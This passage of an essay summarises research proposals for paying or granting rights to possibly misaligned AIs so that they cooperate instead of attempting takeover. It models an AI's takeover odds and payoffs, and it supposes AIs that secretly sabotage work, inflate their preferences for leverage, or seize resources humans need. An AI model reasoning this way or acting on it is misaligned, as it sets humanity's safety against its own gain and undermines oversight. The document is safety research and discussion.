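Disagreement among the AIs would reduce how much humanity had to offer an AI to cooperate. If 20 AIs with different goals had a 40 per cent chance of taking over together, and each was equally likely to end up in charge, each could expect only 2 per cent of the resources from joining in.

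Other AIs might want no more than a millionth of the universe. Finnveden thinks humans would probably give them this even without a promise, since it would be enough for one person in a thousand to give up a thousandth of their resources out of gratitude. AIs that value resources logarithmically would be nearly as easy to satisfy. By one estimate, the universe could support 10^54 lives. If a billion AIs shared a millionth of it, each could support 10^39 lives, and if they shared a tenth, each could support 10^44. Measured in tenfold increases over a single life, the smaller share would be worth 39 and the larger one only 44.

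Payments may work best with an AI whose utility is partly linear in resources and partly easy to satisfy. Suppose a tiny payment gives it half its maximum utility, and the other half grows in proportion to its resources. If it is guaranteed the tiny payment by cooperating, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Promising another 1 per cent of all resources raises that threshold to 50.5 per cent. For a purely linear AI, the same promise raises the threshold from zero to 1 per cent.

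If an AI's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the promise prevents twice as many takeover attempts by the linear AI as by the mixed one, but nearly all of the linear AI's attempts would have failed. The promise therefore reduces the risk of a takeover by only 0.005 percentage points with the linear AI, compared with 0.25 with the mixed one. Finnveden expects the real difference to be smaller, because most AIs would probably be either very likely or very unlikely to succeed.

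He also suggests two amounts, neither of which comes from a bargaining solution. A company could offer an AI $1 billion for convincing evidence that it is misaligned, to spend as it likes as long as this doesn't make a takeover more likely. He also estimates that promising 10 per cent of a leading company's shares for payments to AIs might reduce the risk of a takeover by about 0.14 percentage points, but warns against taking this figure at face value.

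### Why an AI might trust the promise

In these deals the AI often has to help first and trust humans to pay later. It can't rely on the courts, because AIs aren't legal persons. Redwood Research suggests that the foundation's trustees should have a legal duty to represent the AI, and that most of the money should stay in escrow until better tools can show whether the AI kept its side of the deal. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) relies more on particular people keeping their word and less on how courts would decide novel cases.

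Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) is one of several proposals to give AIs rights, such as the right to own property, so that they have less reason to use violence. An AI with such rights might prefer earning wealth lawfully to risking a failed coup. But if the AI became strong enough to win easily, it might gain more by taking the land and sunlight that humans need than by trading with them.

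The developer Anthropic has committed to storing its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, indefinitely. This makes it possible to pay a model later, but the commitment doesn't include any resources for the model. In the discussion of Finnveden's notes, one commenter suggested that companies should promise never to turn off an AI permanently. Another pointed out that an AI with a task to finish can't do it while its weights are in storage.

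A more serious worry is that developers control almost everything an AI sees. They could fake an offer, learn the AI's secrets, then wipe its memory and start again. Finnveden replies that an AI needs only enough confidence in an offer to make cooperation worth the risk. When a promise takes little to fulfil, a company may find it easier to make real arrangements than to fake all the evidence. He also argues that if developers could deceive an AI perfectly, the risk of a takeover would probably be low. The AIs that most need convincing would therefore be better at recognising a real offer.

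Humans, in turn, can't easily tell what an AI wants or whether it has secretly sabotaged its work. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests paying these AIs after AI has transformed the world, when checking their past behaviour should take very little effort. In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, a commenter added that humans could promise payment without asking for a reply. An AI could then earn its reward without first admitting to being misaligned.

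*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* discusses work that humans can't check. A hungry dog is less likely to obey when its trainer can't see it or when it can find food elsewhere. Similarly, an AI whose easily satisfied wants have already been met may be able to concentrate on the task.

### Rewarding the wrong AI

One commenter on the Redwood proposal thought it broke the rule against negotiating with terrorists. But refusing to pay ransoms works because kidnappers who expect no money have no reason to take hostages. Refusing to trade with an AI that is already misaligned wouldn't make it aligned, and humans would lose its help.

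Another commenter suggested punishing failed takeover attempts instead. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips by cooperating and 100 by taking over. If a failed attempt is worth zero to it, a takeover is worth trying when its chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. If humans can make failure as bad as losing 100 paperclips, the threshold rises to 55 per cent. Finnveden opposes this and fears that it would lead humanity "down a very dark road". Humans would be the ones making threats, and the AI might have good reason to ignore them.

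Paying AIs according to what they want could also reward the wrong ones. A commenter proposed offering much more to AIs with linear value than to easily satisfied ones, because AIs with linear value need more to make cooperation worthwhile. Finnveden notices a similar problem with one of his own suggestions, to pay each AI enough that it doesn't regret helping. A paperclip maximiser willing to destroy humanity would then earn more than a staple maximiser with scruples about harming people. AIs might also make their preferences more aggressive to get a better offer. Paying both maximisers according to the value of their help would treat them more equally, but humans would have to estimate what would have happened without that help, and the paperclip maximiser might still prefer to attempt a takeover.
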